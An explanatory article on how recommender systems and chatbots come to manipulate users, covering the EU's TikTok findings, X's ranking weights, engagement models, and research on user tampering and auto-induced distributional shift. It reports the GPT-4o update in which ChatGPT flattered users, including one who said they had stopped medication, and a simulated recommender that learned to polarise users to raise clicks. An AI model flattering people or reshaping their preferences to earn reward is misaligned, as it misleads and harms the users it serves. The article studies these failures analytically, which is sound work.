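# How recommenders and chatbots come to manipulate users, and what their developers must explain

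## What counts as manipulation by a recommender or a chatbot

A recommender system is software that selects and orders videos, posts, products or other items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. A chatbot, or conversational system, is a program built on a language model that talks with people as a general assistant, a companion or a sales agent. Both constantly influence their users, and much of that influence is harmless or welcome. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, usually without the person noticing. Researchers disagree about where it begins. The disagreement matters in practice because either kind of system can come to manipulate people without its designers intending it.

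TikTok's "For You" feed plays an endless stream of videos that software picks for each viewer. In November 2026 the European Commission said, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the feed appeared to violate the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reported that investigators deliberately chose lawful videos that broke none of TikTok's own rules. The investigators attributed the harm to repetition and said that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok can still contest these preliminary findings.

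The chatbot case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to a Reddit post shared by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), a user asked about a business selling literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting in $30,000. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected worse examples, including a reply that praised a user for speaking their truth after they claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

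### How the two systems choose

A large platform has too many items to score each one for every user. Its software therefore first cuts the pool, potentially millions of items, to about 500 candidates that might plausibly interest the user, according to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on social media feeds. X's published code draws these candidates partly from accounts the user follows and partly from the rest of the network. A trained model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, based largely on how similar users responded to similar posts.

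*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes what X did with those predictions. For each post the model estimated the probability of a reply, a repost, a like and several other reactions, among them negative feedback. A formula then combined the estimates, and the ranking followed the result:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

An invented example shows how much the multipliers matter. Suppose post A has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while post B has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Leaving out the other terms, A scores 0.32 and B about 0.27, so A appears higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the weight on likes stays at 0.5, A now scores 0.15 and B 0.225, so B appears higher. The order flips because the platform changed how much it values a reply, while its forecasts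 about the user stayed the same. A reply is also only a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for whatever good the post does the reader, since people also reply to things that infuriate them.

A chatbot composes its output, so its developer has to shape its behaviour in advance. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

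When a user sends a message, the trained model receives it along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and generates a reply. The company can change the system prompt without retraining the model. OpenAI did this late on a Sunday night to reduce the effects of the April update while it prepared to withdraw the update completely.

Recommenders and chatbots both depend on a weighted list of measurements that someone at a company chose. The April update to ChatGPT added a new measurement to its list, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its replies less accurate or its advice less sound.

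### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation by people and by machines, and sorted their elements along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They did not settle on one combination. Each axis is hard to measure, and each causes some problems whether a definition includes it or leaves it out.

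An incentive to influence someone exists when the influence would raise the system's reward in training, whether or not the system ever learns to exert it. A feed that earns reward for engagement has an incentive to draw viewers into a very long video series, since people dislike abandoning something they have already spent time on. Carroll and colleagues consider it insufficient to look for incentives only in the objective function, the quantity that training makes as large as possible, because a language model can also learn manipulation by imitating manipulative text, even if nothing in the objective reveals it. They recommend examining the whole training set-up, and causal diagrams (which the next section works through) give a way of doing so. How easily the system can affect people and how far ahead its rewards reach also matter, since no feed can addict anyone with a single video.

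Incentive works poorly as part of a definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, because it lacks the data or training. A system with random settings could also, with some tiny probability, manipulate people without ever having been rewarded for it, and those people would be just as manipulated. Including incentive is still useful in practice because designers can change it. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

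Carroll and colleagues use a notion of intent that does not require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about the system's moral status, and they hold its designers responsible regardless. They review a test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner under which, roughly, a system intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and the action was at least as good as any alternative by the system's own utility function and model of the world. This test is hard to apply to a language model, which has no world model that an investigator can inspect directly. A more behavioural approach is to change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

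Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be intentional. Susser and colleagues define it as intentional, while Baron argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate a problem with leaving intent out of the definition, using a system that is still exploring and tries actions it does not reliably repeat. If one of those actions happens to influence a user covertly and harmfully, and the objective happens to reward it, the system counts as a manipulator for what looks like an accident. However, there is no agreed way yet to apply a definition that includes intent.

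Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. People cannot consent to influence they haven't noticed, and they may fail to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of warnings about manipulative chatbots, defines manipulation entirely in terms of covertness, as an AI system covertly steering a user toward an objective the user cannot see. Researchers can measure covertness by asking people whether they noticed any attempt to influence them, but people misunderstand these systems, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. A rougher proxy is how well people understand the system, for example whether they can predict what it will do.

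It is harder to decide what the person must be unaware *of*. A TikTok viewer knows that software picks the videos, but may not know that the seconds spent on each one affect the selection. The man with the business idea could hardly miss the praise, but he couldn't see that training had favoured it. Depending on how much awareness one requires, both cases are covert or neither is. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, but admit they have no answer that holds in every context to the question of what the person must be unaware of. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by language models, is less strict. Its taxonomy lists features such as hidden intent, exploitation of weaknesses and tailoring to the individual, and an act can count as manipulation without having all of them.

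People worry about manipulation because of the harm it can do, but harm may be the hardest of the four to define. Richens and colleagues proposed a counterfactual test, under which an action harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off without it. Applying this test to a feed requires a baseline for what would have happened without the feed. Users' former selves are a poor baseline because people change anyway and many changes are good; a news feed, for example, is supposed to update beliefs. Some researchers instead estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted without a recommender. But that could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. And if users would have drifted towards the political extremes on their own, it is far from clear that this natural drift should be protected. Choosing a baseline therefore involves a value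 judgement, which the mathematics that follows can make easy to miss.

Evans and Kasirzadeh, among others, have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it causes harm. Carroll and colleagues object with the example of a tutoring system that learns what order to set maths exercises in. It is designed to have an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A student can also knowingly ask for such influence. This objection seems decisive against the broad definition, but the definition could still serve as a screening rule. It would flag every system with an incentive to change people, and someone would then judge which changes those people would accept.

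### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

A chatbot whose operator wants a customer to renew a subscription is using rational persuasion if it gives accurate prices and sound reasons and leaves the customer free to weigh them. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. If the chatbot plays on the customer's guilt or fear so that they never scrutinize the evidence, it is manipulating them.

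Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, for instance by inventing a price rise that takes effect tomorrow. Carroll et al. and Akbulut et al. both treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also rely only on true statements, as when someone tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes.

Coercion removes a person's acceptable alternatives without impairing her reasoning. A customer who renews a service because it will otherwise delete her only copies of family photographs fully understands her situation. Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing what they cost, as when a renewal box is ticked by default. Critics have long called some nudges manipulative, and the charge is most convincing for dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend, such as a subscription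 that takes one click to start and a great deal of effort to cancel.

The line between manipulation and other kinds of influence is not always clear. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, yet few people would call them manipulation without hesitating. Researchers also define the terms differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, whereas Carroll and colleagues contrast the two and say that a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded. Results reported as "persuasion" may therefore reflect honest argument, manipulation or a mixture.

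### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues avoid part of the dispute about harm by dividing harm into two kinds. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, because trying to bypass someone's reasoning fails to respect their capacity to decide. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. If ChatGPT's praise for the stick business was manipulation, it involved process harm even if the user dismissed it. Outcome harm would have occurred if the praise had led the user to spend the $30,000 on the business.

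Each half has a measurable proxy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result. A later section describes the experiments that measure them. Measuring the two separately lets a developer find fault with a model before release, before any customer has been harmed. This is harder under a rule based only on outcomes, such as the EU AI Act's ban on certain techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

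The scheme fits chatbots better than feeds, because a reader can mark sentences in a chatbot's transcript as flattery or false urgency. A feed consists of videos made by other people. Each video may not be manipulative on its own, so any manipulation would have to be in the selection. This may be partly why the Commission's case against TikTok relies so heavily on outcomes, specifically users' mental health.

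### What a company intends and what a system learns

In February 2026, nine months before its finding on the feed, the Commission had issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, which said that features such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Ava Lee of the campaign group People vs Big Tech said that addictive design was "not an accident, it's a business model" (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*, 2026). Whoever is right about the motive, people decided to build infinite scroll, and if it manipulates users, that results from their decision.

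OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone at the company decided ChatGPT should praise people for stopping their medication. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributes the problem to unintended side effects of traits it wanted, such as being supportive. If this is manipulation, the system learned it. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on learned manipulation, which they say comes mainly from imitating manipulative human writing and from training on feedback that a system can make more favorable by influencing the person who gives it.

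The two kinds become harder to tell apart once a company has some warning. Before the April launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. The Commission said that TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but failed to analyse them properly. Baron's term, recklessness, can be relevant even if neither company intended any manipulation, because what a company knew, and when, matters at least as much as what it originally wanted.

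### Three meanings of "explaining"

A user who asks for an explanation usually wants to know why a particular video or reply appeared. The answer "Because you watched similar videos" may be true, but a teenager watching one video about sadness after another would learn almost nothing from it about why they keep appearing.

An explanation can also include what the system optimises, which means the predicted reactions and their weights for a recommender, or the reward signals and their weights for a chatbot. X's published weights are an explanation of this kind. OpenAI's disclosure about thumbs-up data is a partial one because it names the signal but not its weight. Such facts point to incentives, but they cannot establish that the system acted on an incentive or that anyone was harmed.

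Finally, a developer can report what its tests showed, if it ran the right ones. OpenAI admitted that its evaluations before the April launch generally looked good, but that none of those it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. An outsider who had seen only the results would have felt reassured. Outsiders can also run their own tests without waiting for the other kinds of explanation. The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Martin, one official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

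## How maximising engagement rewards a recommender for changing its users

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, published part of the code behind its feed and the weights in its ranking formula. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. Twitter's formula, which he described as a standard type, is the weighted sum of predicted reactions from the previous section.

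In the first version of the weights, compared with a repost, a like counted half as much, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author then answered 75 times as much, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon halved the weight on replies. Social Media Today complained in *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* that X had then let the published code go out of date. X released a new version in January 2026 and added its working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

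| Predicted response | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 27, then 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |
| Each second of viewing | apparently none | 0.004 |

The 2023 figure for reports comes from helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The 2026 figures come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, in which a blogger traces the new code with help from AI.

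These weights multiply the model's forecast for one particular viewer, and the formula ignores how many likes or reports a post already has. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that one report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim that went around because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. If a viewer has a 0.1% chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what a 47% chance of a like would add. Rare actions also need large weights, because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise hardly affect the score. So X's weight of 20 on copying a link doesn't mean that the company values a copied link 40 times as much as a like.

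In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter apparently had no term for viewing time in its score, because a feed that rewards involuntary attention will promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at. The score now includes viewing time at 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing adds as much as a like predicted with certainty. The score is the same whether the viewer spends those two minutes learning something or is simply unable to look away.

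Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that better signals can narrow this gap but never close it, because a recommender always has to work with proxies. The gap seems considerable on X, where the feed amplified posts that conflicted with users' stated values in a study of 715 users described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

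### Why longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the gap would appear even if a platform cared only about its users' happiness, as long as it judged that happiness by their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. A guest who has eaten nearly all the chips may love them, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at how much the guest ate will refill the bowl in both cases.

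Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. "System 1" reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 gets to decide. Three properties of the content matter:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, which has to compete with W, the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
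- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes system 1 want another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While system 2 is still interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once system 2 has had enough, the user remains stuck for as long as system 1 keeps wanting the next item. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Therefore:

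expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps the user away from the platform altogether.

To illustrate the problem the platform faces with invented numbers, suppose an average item is worth 2 and the alternative use of the time is worth 1.

| Content | q | p | Items seen | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
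| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

Both changes double the session from 10 items to 20, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other eliminates it. A platform that records only session length can't tell which has happened, so it would count both as equally successful.

The zero in the last row reflects a general result. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. Raising moreishness lengthens sessions for as long as the visit is worth anything to the user, so a platform that maximises session length will use up all of that value. If it goes slightly too far, the user quits. The platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to nothing, which would fit the familiar case of a very heavy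 user who suddenly deletes their account.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose more moreish items are also somewhat more valuable, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 now increases the benefit from 10 to 11 and the session from 10 items to 11. But the longest sessions, of about 24 items, come at p ≈ 0.93, where the benefit is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit for small improvements, but not when a platform maximises it.

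Some of the model's assumptions are generous. It defines the deliberate self's wishes as the user's real ones, although people may reasonably disagree about which of their wishes are real. It also assumes that users correctly foresee how much a visit will benefit them. Someone who underestimated how tempting the platform is would presumably keep returning even though the visits left them worse off. Most importantly for manipulation, users' preferences never change in the model. It deliberately excludes the effect of past consumption on later wants, which occurs with addictive substances. The model therefore shows that engagement can be a poor proxy even when a user's preferences are fixed, but it doesn't explain why a recommender might shift those preferences.

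### How the horizon changes the best choice

What matters is the optimisation horizon, meaning how far ahead the rewards counted in training reach. A myopic recommender counts only the next response.

In this invented example, a recommender can show a user mixed content or outrage. She clicks mixed content with probability 0.4, however often she sees it. She clicks the first outraged post with probability 0.3, and each one she sees raises the probability for the next by 0.1, up to 0.75. The table gives the expected total number of clicks if the recommender shows only one kind of content.

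| Number of showings | Mixed content | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.25 |

A recommender that maximises clicks on the next showing alone shows mixed content. Over three showings, mixed content and outrage get equal clicks, and from four onwards outrage gets more. Combining the two never beats the better of the two columns, because showing outraged posts early can raise the total only if more of them follow. Outraged posts get fewer clicks at first, but they change the user into someone who clicks more. A recommender can therefore have a reason to make its user angrier even when its only objective is total clicks.

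Many systems use a discount factor, γ, instead of a fixed number of steps. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. With the numbers above and showings that never end, showing outrage earns more total discounted reward once γ exceeds about 0.51, so the recommender doesn't have to look very far ahead to favour it.

A myopic recommender can also change the user in this way by accident. If it shows two outraged posts while exploring, the user will click the next one with probability 0.5, which is higher than 0.4, so the recommender will keep showing them. But its training did not reward it for causing the change.

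These numbers don't make the change bad, either. The numbers would be the same if the user were slowly acquiring a taste for opera instead of outrage, which she may later be grateful for.

### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

Causal influence diagrams are a way to look for such incentives without assuming any numbers. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it makes that decision, and any other arrow shows that one thing affects another.

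Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew such a diagram for a feed that learns by reinforcement. At step x, the system's state Sₓ is essentially a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations. The system makes a recommendation Aₓ, and the user's response updates the record to Sₓ₊₁. Comparing the two records shows whether the recommendation succeeded, which determines the reward Rₓ.

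This version misses something, as they illustrate with two students. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so their records are identical. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the system now recommends an article about federal politics to both of them, Alice is more likely to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle, θ, for the interests and opinions that the record doesn't capture. These affect how the user responds, and what the user reads may in turn affect them. The diagram now contains this path:

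Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁

A recommendation changes the user's interests, which affect her response to the next recommendation and therefore the next reward. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable whenever a path leads from the system's decision to its reward through that variable. The recommender therefore has such an incentive on the user's interests. A recommender that maximises only the immediate reward, Rₓ, does not, because the change in her interests can affect rewards only from Rₓ₊₁ onwards.

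An incentive in this technical sense means only that the system *could* affect its reward through the user's opinions, whether or not doing so would increase that reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call a particular influence an instrumental goal only if it also raises the expected reward. In the outrage example, the system already has an incentive with a horizon of two showings, since the first post affects the second click, but showing outrage still yields a reward of 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the alternative. With a horizon of four, changing the user becomes an instrumental goal.

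Any feed that counts later clicks is likely to contain such a path, so an investigator learns fairly little from finding one. Showing that there is none would be far more useful, because it would rule out this kind of incentive. But that conclusion is only reliable if the diagram is accurate. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which circles and arrows the diagram of a real system needs, and that the boundary between a person's preferences and her beliefs is hard to draw.

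### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans say "user tampering" occurs when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They give two definitions, one for what a system could learn and one for what it has learned, because these may differ.

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning can learn to tamper with a user if and only if it has an instrumental goal to affect that user's interests at some step.

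A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

The definition of exploitation is hard to apply because it requires a second training run on people who can't be influenced by anything they read, and such people exist only in simulations. Taken literally, it is also too easy to satisfy. Two training runs may differ in some obscure state by chance, which would be enough, and a music service that patiently introduced a willing listener to opera would count as tampering. The definition identifies systems that take advantage of their influence over preferences, which seems a necessary part of this kind of learned manipulation, but it does not depend on whether anyone was harmed or would have agreed.

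### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Researchers had already studied a similar problem, reward tampering, and proposed several solutions. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the standard used to score its work. For example, a household robot might earn reward according to its own estimate of what its owner wants. It could then ask leading questions to shift that estimate towards easy chores, and earn plenty of reward even though the owner's wishes hadn't changed.

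A click on a feed earns the same reward before and after the user changes, so the reward function stays intact. The change affects how often she clicks, and her behaviour is part of the system's environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore describe user tampering as "transition tampering", after the function that gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

Because of this distinction, three of the proposed solutions fail. All three require that the hidden quantity has no influence on what the system observes next, a condition called uninformativity. In a feed, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, and these influence the system's observations, which are her clicks. A designer could meet the condition by removing all record of past success from the state, but the system could then no longer connect its recommendations with their results, and making that connection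 is the reason for using reinforcement learning.

A fourth solution does carry over in principle. The designer models the user's initial preferences and rewards the system for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks she actually makes. In the outrage example, every outraged post would earn 0.3 however much the user had changed. Ten of them would earn 3.0, against 4.0 for mixed content, so changing her would not increase the system's reward.

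People also change for their own reasons. If a user became interested in politics through a friend, the feed would go on showing her little about it, because the model would still be based on her old interests. Updating the model from her clicks would fix that, but the model would then also include changes the recommender had caused. A designer would have to separate those from the natural changes, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

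### A recommender that learned to polarise

Whether a learning system would actually find such a strategy is a separate matter. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on a small artificial feed with five simulated users. In each session the recommender makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns 1 for every click. The users start with these click probabilities:

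| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the probability that he will click on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The centrist doesn't react this way. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown in the session and how many of them the user clicked.

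The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each state and corrects those estimates through trial and error. Industrial systems would more plausibly use deep Q-learning, which relies on a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler version because it provably converges towards the best policy. A deep version might settle on a harmless policy, leaving open whether changing users would earn more reward. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click at the end of a session counted almost as much as one at the start.

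They then ran the finished policy through 10,000 sessions with each user. With left-wing users, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, and the responses made it possible to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often than before. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist got recommendations that suited his existing preferences. The same three phases appeared when the researchers tried four new users with different starting probabilities.

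A rough calculation shows why showing unpopular articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose that each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth (an invented figure). Showing him 30 left-wing articles from the start would produce 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles would produce only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the probability from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then produce about 17 clicks, for a total of nearly 18. The trained policy can't do quite this well, because it has to use part of the session to find out who the user is.

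In the simulation, the polarising policy apparently had only a modest advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate. The alternative earned similar rewards, though its random phase will have polarised users a little too. The researchers find this alarming because repeated training kept leading to the polarising policy even though a safer one did about as well. A more hopeful reading is that a platform might lose very little by ruling out polarising policies.

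The researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation themselves, and they say it greatly simplifies real polarisation. They took the idea from work by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. So the simulation adds no evidence that people react this way, and it can't show how strong the effect might be.

The recommender was given no description of the effect and no instruction to use it. It learned from clicks alone that showing a run of unpopular articles would raise later rewards, and which articles would work on which users. The centrist is a useful control, since the recommender behaved harmlessly towards the one user it couldn't polarise. The objection therefore doesn't refute the main result that, if users can be changed in a way that raises later rewards, an ordinary learning method can discover this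 and act on it.

Other simplifications seem more damaging to the comparison with real feeds. The simulated users can't leave, whereas a real reader who got seven or eight disliked articles in a row might close the app, and the recommender would lose all the later clicks. "Polarised" also means only that a user has become more likely to click on articles from their own side, which isn't quite the same as holding a more extreme opinion. In a real feed, any such effect would probably be small and mixed up with other influences on the user, so a learner might never detect it. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for simulations with a wider range of sources, longer sessions and users who also change for outside reasons, and for a test of deep Q-learning.

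### Whether deployed feeds look ahead

This matters most if real feeds optimise for later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms had begun to adopt reinforcement learning, but the papers they cite for this came from Facebook in 2018 and 2020, and are too old to show how any large feed works in 2026.

X's code is much more recent and suggests the opposite. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and those the paper lists are all about the viewer's response to that post, such as a reply, a click on a link or the number of seconds spent looking. Following the author comes closest to a lasting effect, because it changes which posts reach the viewer later. The code also contains a trial-and-error method for showing posts from small accounts, but this method is off by default and chooses posts by their likely rate of likes. As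 published, then, the ranking step is myopic. It has no term for how much the viewer will use X next month, so it doesn't directly reward changing her to get more clicks later.

That is only partly reassuring, since X is just one platform. Its feed also adapts quickly to changes in a user's tastes, including changes the feed itself caused, because the model bases its predictions on the last 128 posts the user engaged with, as Social Media Today reported in January. And X has kept some systems private, including those that use its chatbot Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

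People can also lengthen the horizon without changing the model. As Kleinberg and colleagues describe, platforms routinely give different groups of users different versions of a feed and keep the version that produces more engagement. Suppose a platform tested weights that favoured mixed content against weights that favoured outrage, and its users behaved like the one in the invented example. Mixed content would win if the test stopped after one showing, but outrage would win by 6.25 clicks to 4.0 if it ran for ten. The engineers might well then adopt the outrage weights without learning that they had won by changing the people in the test.

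## Training and design choices that expose, hide or remove the incentive

Two recommenders with the same objective and users can behave differently, because training determines which ways of earning reward a system can discover. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very small models. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A feed can change who visits, for instance when inflammatory articles put off moderate readers, or what the remaining readers click on. Either change may make clicks easier to predict, so a feed scored on the accuracy of its predictions can raise its score by changing its readers.

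Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm constantly makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake when they hear it.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that "the system has an incentive" might mean.

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
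- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does it.

If some types of reader are harder to predict than others, the feed has an incentive to drive them away. Training that counts only the next click may hide this incentive, and a procedure that compares versions of the feed over a longer period may reveal it. Even then, the feed may not drive those readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make them leave.

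A recommender that seems harmless may simply not have had enough training yet to learn to manipulate users, so its good behaviour is difficult to interpret. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", tasks so easy that a learner should pursue any incentive its training revealed.

### A prediction task with a shortcut

In the supervised test, a model with no inputs predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. The loss is squared error and both numbers have a mean of zero, so the intended answer is to predict 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² if a hidden state s equals 1, and zero if s equals 0. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, s will be 0 at the next step; otherwise it will be 1.

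Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ raises the expected squared error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but it also makes y₁ exactly zero at the next step and so easy to predict. If σ² is 1, a model that always does this has a total expected error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for the intended answer.

Ordinary training passes this test. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model after each step in the direction that would have reduced the error on that step. On average, these adjustments pull the prediction for y₂ back towards 0, because the benefit comes one step too late to affect them.

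The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Gradient descent is the "inner loop" and this selection is the "outer loop". The loss is unchanged, but a model that happens to predict more than 0.5 for y₂ gets a y₁ that is easier to predict, so it scores better and is likely to be copied. With large populations, the models often failed the test.

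### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximise only the current round's reward and defect. Cooperation is the undesirable behaviour here, because it corresponds to giving up a click now in order to change the user for later.

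The agents almost always defected without an outer loop, but often cooperated with population-based training, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five agents all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores ½, and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. Two rounds later, both defectors are playing against their own earlier defections and scoring −½, so the outer loop begins to replace them with cooperators.

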